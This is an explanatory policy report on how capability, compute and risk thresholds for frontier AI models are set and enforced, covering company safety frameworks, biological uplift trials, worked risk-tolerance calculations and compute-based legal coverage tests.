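# Setting and enforcing capability thresholds for frontier AI models

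## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a specified level of AI ability that triggers a planned response. A company or government describes something an AI model might become able to do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and specifies the response, which could be stronger protections, an outside review, a delayed release, or a halt to further work. The thresholds in this report apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The reason to plan the response before the ability appears is that developers cannot fully predict what their next model will be able to do, and some protections take a long time to build.

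Most thresholds now in use appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies publish their thresholds, tests and promised responses. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### Compute, risk and capability

A rule-maker can also set thresholds based on the computation used to build a model or the risk it poses. The industry association Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with these two main alternatives.

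A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or developer falls under a rule. Developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The figure is easy to measure, and a developer knows it roughly before training begins. Legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But computation is only a rough measure of ability. Models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous small model and cover a harmless large one. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute thresholds at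 most as an initial filter. They can determine who has to run tests, but not what should follow from the results.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, meaning probability combined with severity of harm, that a developer may not exceed. A hypothetical example is a cap of one chance in a million per year that a model causes an event killing a thousand people. In principle, the cap can directly determine whether a model may go ahead. Aviation regulators work this way, limiting the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can because aircraft have a long record and engineers understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability that a model will cause such harm. Choosing the cap also means deciding how much harm is tolerable in exchange for the benefits, which engineering data can't determine.

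Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A developer can test for an ability before release, and an ability is more closely tied to harm than the number of operations used in training. But it is only one factor in the risk. The risk from novices making a pathogen depends on how many people would try, how much the model improves each one's chances, how well the developer keeps that help from them, and how many people the pathogen would kill. A capability threshold sets a level only for the second of these. Crossing one therefore normally triggers a requirement for safeguards, which lower risk without removing the capability, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Meta has tried a variant in which the developer starts from a catastrophic outcome and assesses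 whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to it.

### The if-then commitment

The promise that joins a threshold to its response is called an if-then commitment, and it has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the standard account of it, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The safeguards must come first, so if they are not ready when a model gains the ability, the developer delays its release, and if necessary its development, until they are.

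Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is political. People who disagree sharply about whether dangerous AI is close can still sign the same commitment. Those who think it is imminent expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little beyond the testing. Test designers also get a definite question to answer, and a company's security team knows what it must have ready and roughly by when.

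He conceded that the scheme has three limits. No test can prove that a model lacks the ability, so people who think the danger is huge and near may find the scheme too lax however carefully a company runs it. The scheme suits sudden, preventable catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. He also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, so he treated them as a prototype for regulation.

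### One threshold, from harm to check

Developers have worked through the example of biological weapons furthest. Few people have the expertise to make a given weapon, and very few of those would want to. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Whether this ends in catastrophe also depends on facts outside AI, such as how easily a stranger can order synthetic DNA.

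The next step is to turn the fear into a testable ability. In Karnofsky's example, the model gives a substantial chance of success, such as better than one in ten, to someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no such figures and sets the threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Both are meant to capture uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than with other tools.

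Testers cannot have novices try to build and release a bioweapon, so they use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or quiz the model on biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

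Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that results on its tests had risen so far that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model gave novices meaningful help. It had not established that the model did give such help. Its policy still required stricter safeguards, because they applied either when a model reached the threshold or when the company could not show that the model was well short of it.

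Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the response. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for a graded set of safeguards.) Separate AI classifiers monitor what users send and what the model returns, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. A bounty program pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The company also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorize access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a tight enough limit would make copying them out slow, giving security staff time to notice a theft.

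Later evidence did not settle whether the model had needed all this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the forbidden experiment. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had internet access only, and half also had leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect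 from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models.

Someone then has to check the company's reasoning, and that has mostly been the company itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk from weapons of this known kind as "very low but not negligible" with the safeguards in place. Outsiders have examined related parts of the case. METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material, reviewed the report's section on automated research. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which used public evidence, looked at a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, and objected that the judgment may have rested on fewer than ten experts. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, crossing the novice-weapon threshold does not by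 itself require outside review. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for it.

### From one company to a dozen, and into law

Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on September 19, 2023. It covered only large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI followed late that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind had published a framework by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier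 AI Safety Policies* (2024), only these three companies had published detailed policies before the summit.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and state laws in California and New York now call for large developers to write and publish such frameworks. Anthropic (2026) attributes this partly to the earlier voluntary frameworks.

By 2026, companies had begun to reach capability thresholds they had set with future models in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

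METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025, checking them for nine elements. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
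| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 |

All the companies promise safeguards, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not state a level of ability that would call for more of them. The bottom row covers elicitation, the effort spent in testing to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but make no commitment to elicitation, and METR singles out the same two companies for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. The table records what companies had written down at the end of 2025, not what they do in practice. Anthropic has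 since rewritten its framework.

### Where a threshold can fail

A capability threshold may be set in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not warrant those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. In 2026 it also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" a threat actor to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, by the company's own account, its models may already meet the old description but do not meet the new one. The wording alone doesn't show whether the change corrected a badly drawn threshold or weakened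 a good one.

Even a well-chosen threshold has no effect on developers it doesn't cover. A compute threshold can miss a small but capable model, and a voluntary framework binds only the company that writes it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organizations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework.

Testers may also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the hands-on skill that a novice supposedly cannot get from text. Its counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If the paper is right, an assessment that relies on this barrier may be falsely reassuring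 about unusually determined people, who matter most.

A company can also detect that a model has crossed a threshold but fail to carry out the response. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the filters in the biological example did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, and that 133 million conversations went through without them.

Finally, a threshold can fail if one developer respects it and the others do not. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026 it had concluded that this mostly had not happened, partly because the test results were too ambiguous to convince anyone. Its current policy separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it believes that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the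 pace of development.

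## Deriving a threshold from a harm

To set a threshold in the right place, a developer has to work backwards from a harm to an ability. It chooses a harm, describes how a model could lead to it, finds the step where most people now fail for lack of skill, and specifies the model ability that would get them past it. Then the developer, or a regulator, must decide how much added risk is acceptable. Safety frameworks describe the ability in the most detail and the acceptable risk in the least, but a threshold such as "helps novices make a weapon" is usable only once someone has decided how much help is too much.

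### From the harm to the ability

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets thresholds for a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible way the capability could lead to such a harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not meet these criteria in April 2025, and OpenAI put them on a list for further research.

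These criteria favor single catastrophes. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that this focus leaves out harms that build up across many systems, such as large-scale discrimination or job losses. Deriving a threshold works poorly for these cumulative harms because there is no single step at which a model goes from safe to dangerous. It works much better for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

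A risk model is a map of the routes to a harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider it extremely difficult to map every route for a general-purpose technology and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. A developer that does this may overlook a route and so test for the wrong ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of grading criteria, gives credit to developers that have people search for dangers without a fixed checklist and that revise the risk model when the search turns up a new route.

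The next task is to find the stage that most limits an attacker's chance of success. A biological attacker has to form a plan, acquire the agent, grow enough of it, turn it into a usable form and release it. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Perfect help can raise the overall chance by a factor of at most 1.11 at a stage that nine in ten attackers already manage, but a hundredfold at a stage that only one in a hundred manages. Small gains also compound, so a 4% improvement at each of the five stages raises the overall chance by more than a fifth.

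Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies a shortage of specialists as the limiting step for novel weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place from design through dissemination. Anthropic called its 2026 change to this wording a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but the change alters what testers should look for, because speeding up the work of a team that already has its specialist no longer counts.

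Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. This definition places the threshold where a harm becomes possible. Koessler and colleagues objected to this approach in 2024, when they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and seldom how likely it was to do so. A threshold set this way can be too strict, since there may be few attackers or society may have good defenses.

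### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 500 people a year try to cause a biological catastrophe and that each has a 0.01% chance of success. The expected number of catastrophes is 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. If a regulator decides to tolerate 0.01 more a year, the total may rise to 0.06, which is a 0.012% chance of success for each attacker. An AI model may therefore multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 1.2.

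In general, if N is the number of attackers, p is each one's chance without the model, and T is the tolerated increase in catastrophes per year, the largest permitted factor is

1 + T / (N × p).

The number of attackers, N, is very uncertain, so the table keeps p and T fixed and varies N by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Attackers a year | Expected catastrophes without the model | Highest permitted chance per attacker | Permitted factor |
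|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0102% | 1.02 |

In the top row of the table, a model could triple an attacker's chance of success without exceeding the tolerance, while in the bottom row a 3% increase would exceed it. If the regulator considers the three cases equally likely, the permitted factor is still only about 1.05, because the case with the most attackers accounts for most of the expected harm. Current tests cannot detect differences this small. The plausible range from the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues includes factors of 1.02 and 1.2, as well as no effect.

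Only the product N × p matters in the formula, so a regulator who knew the rate of catastrophes without AI would not need to count attackers. But catastrophes are too rare to estimate that rate precisely. Twenty years without one would be about 90% likely at a rate of 0.005 a year and 37% likely at 0.05, so that record would hardly help distinguish those two rows of the table. It would be strong evidence against the worst row, a rate of 0.5.

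The example also leaves out people who would attempt an attack because of the model. If 100 more people attempted one, the expected number of catastrophes would reach 0.06 even if the model gave them no real help.

Safeguards reduce the risk that a model's capabilities add. If a model would triple each attacker's chance of success, but its safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting that help, the average factor falls from 3 to 1.2, which is back within the tolerance. The developer can therefore use the calculation to work out both the capability level at which safeguards become necessary and how effective they must then be.

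### Whether to start from risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first fix the risk it will accept, then use a risk model to find the ability at which the risk would exceed that level. The company would then base its decisions mainly on tests for that ability. U.S. nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge which new requirements plants need.

One argument for risk thresholds is consistency. If a company expresses biological and cyber risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, it can set both thresholds at the same level of risk. Without a common unit, it may spend heavily on the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would provide this consistency. But a risk threshold is set in advance, before the company has a finished model and a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. It also leaves the choice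 of safeguards open, so regulators don't have to write today's methods into law.

The main objection is still that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. One reason is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. Raman and colleagues expect estimates for rare catastrophes to produce a very broad plausible range and no clear line. The table above supports this expectation, even though it varied only one of the inputs.

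A company that has promised not to raise its risk threshold may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. In the worked example, an analyst who puts the number of attackers at 50 instead of 500 raises the permitted factor from 1.2 to 3 without changing the official limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate only one stage of the attack, so that nobody can steer the total.

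They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimates look unreliable. This concession gives back to the company much of the discretion that a threshold should remove. The calculation is still worth doing with poor inputs, because a company that writes down a figure such as 500 attackers gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

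### How much risk to tolerate

Koessler and colleagues reviewed how other industries made the same choice. Some regulators looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied a figure from another industry or country.

The U.S. aviation limit for catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Operators in many industries must keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

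Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

The tolerance in the worked example is extremely generous by these standards. If each catastrophe killed 1,000 people, 0.01 a year would be a hundred times the level that is unacceptable under the British transport limits. Replacing that tolerance with one in a million gives a permitted factor of 1.00002, an effect too small for any trial to detect. A developer that adopted the stricter tolerance could therefore never show by testing people that its model was below the threshold, and would have to add safeguards at the first sign that the model helped at all.

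The scope of a tolerance matters as much as its size. U.S. rocket launches once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI developer with a separate tolerance for each kind of weapon also needs to track the total, and to choose the period it covers. Twelve months fits the business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and a one-year limit would miss it.

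Weighing harms against benefits may be the only sound way to set a threshold for AI, because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, but it is also the hardest. Maritime regulators used aviation revenues to measure benefit when they worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as scientific advances, never appear in a company's accounts.

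Raman and colleagues put less weight on finding the right figure. They advise developers and governments to compare a model with a suitable base case, judge whether the increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial", and leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. In the worked example, a cautious margin would mean a limit of 1.02 rather than 1.2. They don't offer a standard scale of severity or definitive probabilities. They want companies, governments, researchers and civil society to work out thresholds together, and would rather have "good, not perfect" ones soon. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators, not companies, have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question on which people would still disagree even with better estimates.

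### The wording now in use

None of the biological, chemical or cyber thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contains a permitted factor or a probability. The table paraphrases them. Its Google DeepMind entries rely on *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and the levels in the biological and chemical column also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

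| Threshold | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon, with effects at least on the scale of COVID-19 | None |
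| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
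| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that could lead to significant but not severe harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Gives the same actors help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Gives help with high-impact attacks on a severe scale |

The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds for known weapons are similar, since both concern someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources rather than training, and its critical level comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. But its two biological levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart in practice.

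The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for novel weapons, but it specifies no baseline in its threshold for non-novel weapons.

A fixed baseline is important because a moving one lets risk build up unnoticed. In the worked example, if each model were measured against the level left by the one before, five in a row could each add the permitted 0.01 and pass, together doubling the expected rate from 0.05 to 0.10. Google uses a fixed baseline to define a threshold, but it considers what other public models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn about a more extreme version of this reasoning, in which each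 company acts recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

Cyber thresholds must be derived differently because cyberattacks are already common. A small percentage increase in a common harm can outweigh a large percentage increase in a rare one. Koessler and colleagues give the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. OpenAI's High threshold accordingly applies to models that remove limits on the volume of attacks.

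Its wording relies on automation, however, and the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The commentary also said the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high". On September 1, 2026, less than seventeen months after publishing that threshold, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met it. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

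Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese nonprofit, defines risk zones using a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. It released this framework in July 2025 with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous safety measures above it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

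*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's own tests, which put every model in the green or yellow zone. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed it for cyber offense. The yellow line gives developers time to prepare, but it does not make the red line easier to place. For example, one biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which a search engine already does to some degree.

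### What "significantly help" leaves undecided

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons depends on the words "significantly help", which could mean help that a person would notice or help that changes the chance of catastrophe. A model can give one kind of help without the other. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. Of 10,000 people who tried, about 9,998 would still fail, and a tester watching a few dozen of them would probably see no successes. Yet with 500 attackers a year, the model would add 0.05 expected catastrophes a year, five times the tolerance in the worked example. Conversely, a model that cuts months of reading to an afternoon has helped its user a great deal, but if that user still cannot grow the organism, the danger has not changed.

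It is also unclear how many people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them.

Karnofsky's version of the threshold, a better than one-in-ten chance for a non-expert with modest means, is more definite. But it covers only one person's chance of success, and the risk also depends on how many such people there are. If all 500 attackers in the example fitted his description, a model that gave each of them a 9% chance would fall below his threshold and still lead to 45 expected catastrophes a year. He presumably assumes that far fewer people would try, but a risk model would have to include an explicit number.

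Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The threshold also includes the word "significantly", so when safeguards are due and whether they are good enough both depend on the same undefined word.

Anthropic says it keeps the wording loose because AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong case for safety, though it admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good case looks like. Flexible wording protects a company from binding itself to a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also lets the company decide what counts as significant after seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding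 in advance because of this danger.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact, since it includes a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic could make "significantly help" more exact too, without knowing the number of attackers, by stating whom the model must not help, what it is comparing the model with, and how large a change in those people's success rate its tests must be able to detect.

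## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

Even if a law words its capability thresholds exactly, it also needs a coverage test, a simple rule for deciding which models or companies have duties under it. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they have nothing to test until training is well under way. If a law covered only models that had already shown a dangerous ability, no developer would have to look for that ability. Duties that concern training itself, such as protecting the weights from theft, would also start too late. Most coverage tests for frontier AI are based on the amount of computation used in training.

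*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, suggests asking three questions about any quantity used to decide whether a rule applies: how early it is known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may exempt itself. Capability is not known early, and it is hard to measure because experts do not yet agree on which evaluations to trust.

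### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, using the approximation

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when training calculates how to adjust it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

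For a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares this figure with the main legal thresholds, as reported in Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) and *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, which develops language models.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What it means to be above the line | The example model |
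|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | A model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose | Above |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Above |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model, with a further test of $500 million in company revenue | Below |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models using biological sequence data | The developer must report to the government | Below |

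The same model therefore counts as a systemic risk under EU law but falls outside California's frontier laws. Tripling both its parameters and its training tokens would take it to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over California's threshold of 10²⁶. The difference between the two thresholds affects many models. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, and according to Rijo far fewer are above 10²⁶.

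*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. This figure is easy to measure, known early and hard to game. With a given method, a developer can't reduce it without making the model worse, but could deliberately make the model score lower on a benchmark. Computation also tracks cost, so a threshold based on it spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

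Outsiders can also estimate computation from the hardware. An NVIDIA A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the example model would take about 5,000 of these chips running for three months, and more chips in practice because they rarely reach their rated speed. A cloud company would notice a customer of that size without seeing the model or its data.

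So far this check is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU law nor the former US order included an independent technical way to verify what developers report. A developer might also spread its training across many small clusters, and a total above the threshold might then go unnoticed. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers extending monitoring to smaller clusters, which would make it harder and more intrusive.

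Proposals and laws also differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training run. When they wrote, later fine-tuning usually added around 1% more operations, and developers repeated it so often that recounting each time would have been a burden. The EU law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law also counts fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

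The case for ignoring later training has weakened since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up the later stages of training on a smaller model. Even a modest amount of later training can determine whether a rule covers a model near the threshold. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training and 14% more afterwards totals 1.03 × 10²⁵, which the EU covers and Heim and Koessler's method would not.

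*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standards for such cases. One of its aims is to avoid discouraging safety work. A rule might discourage it if a developer just below the threshold could stay there by cutting its safety training.

### How a fixed line goes out of date

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation developers need to reach a given ability. If this amount falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / gᵗ FLOP in t years. Anson Ho estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that g is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

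| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Computation needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 12 months | 10²⁴ |
| 50 | 7 months | 4 × 10²² |

On Ho's best guess, an ability that now requires a model at California's compute threshold will require only a model at the EU's threshold in a year, and a tenth of that compute a year later. To keep covering that ability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold tenfold every year. At the fastest rate in the table, the compute required would fall below even the 10²³ threshold in the EU guidelines within two years.

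Estimates of algorithmic progress are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60 times. Researchers often don't know how much computation a model used, so they fit trends to only a few data points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one such method could produce an estimate of 5¹² times a year, which is more than 200 million.

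It is also unclear who benefits from the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from methods that save more compute at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the Transformer, which current language models use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at thirty times that scale. If this pattern holds, developers with small budgets will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments used tiny models, and the researchers extrapolated from them by five orders of magnitude.

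Even so, a twofold gain, at the low end of Ho's range, is enough to cut the requirement to a quarter in two years.

The computation used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. At that rate, a frontier model exactly at the threshold today will have a twenty-fifth of the frontier's computation in two years, and many more models will have crossed the threshold. A threshold meant to catch only the few most advanced models should therefore rise over time, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should fall. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it either way. A statute can settle the direction only if it states which of these purposes the threshold serves.

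### Ability that the count misses

A developer can also raise a model's ability after training, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU law, the former US order and the emerging British code ignore the computation a model uses when answering requests. As an illustration, he suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. Regulators would find this computation much harder to count than training computation because it is spread over huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring those requests would intrude on users' privacy.

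Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to save computation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) casts doubt on whether distillation can save a factor of ten across a broad range of abilities, but finds far larger savings on narrow ones. When researchers distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, the saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Help with weapons or hacking may be closer to these narrow abilities, so distillation could weaken a compute threshold most for the abilities that capability thresholds are meant to cover.

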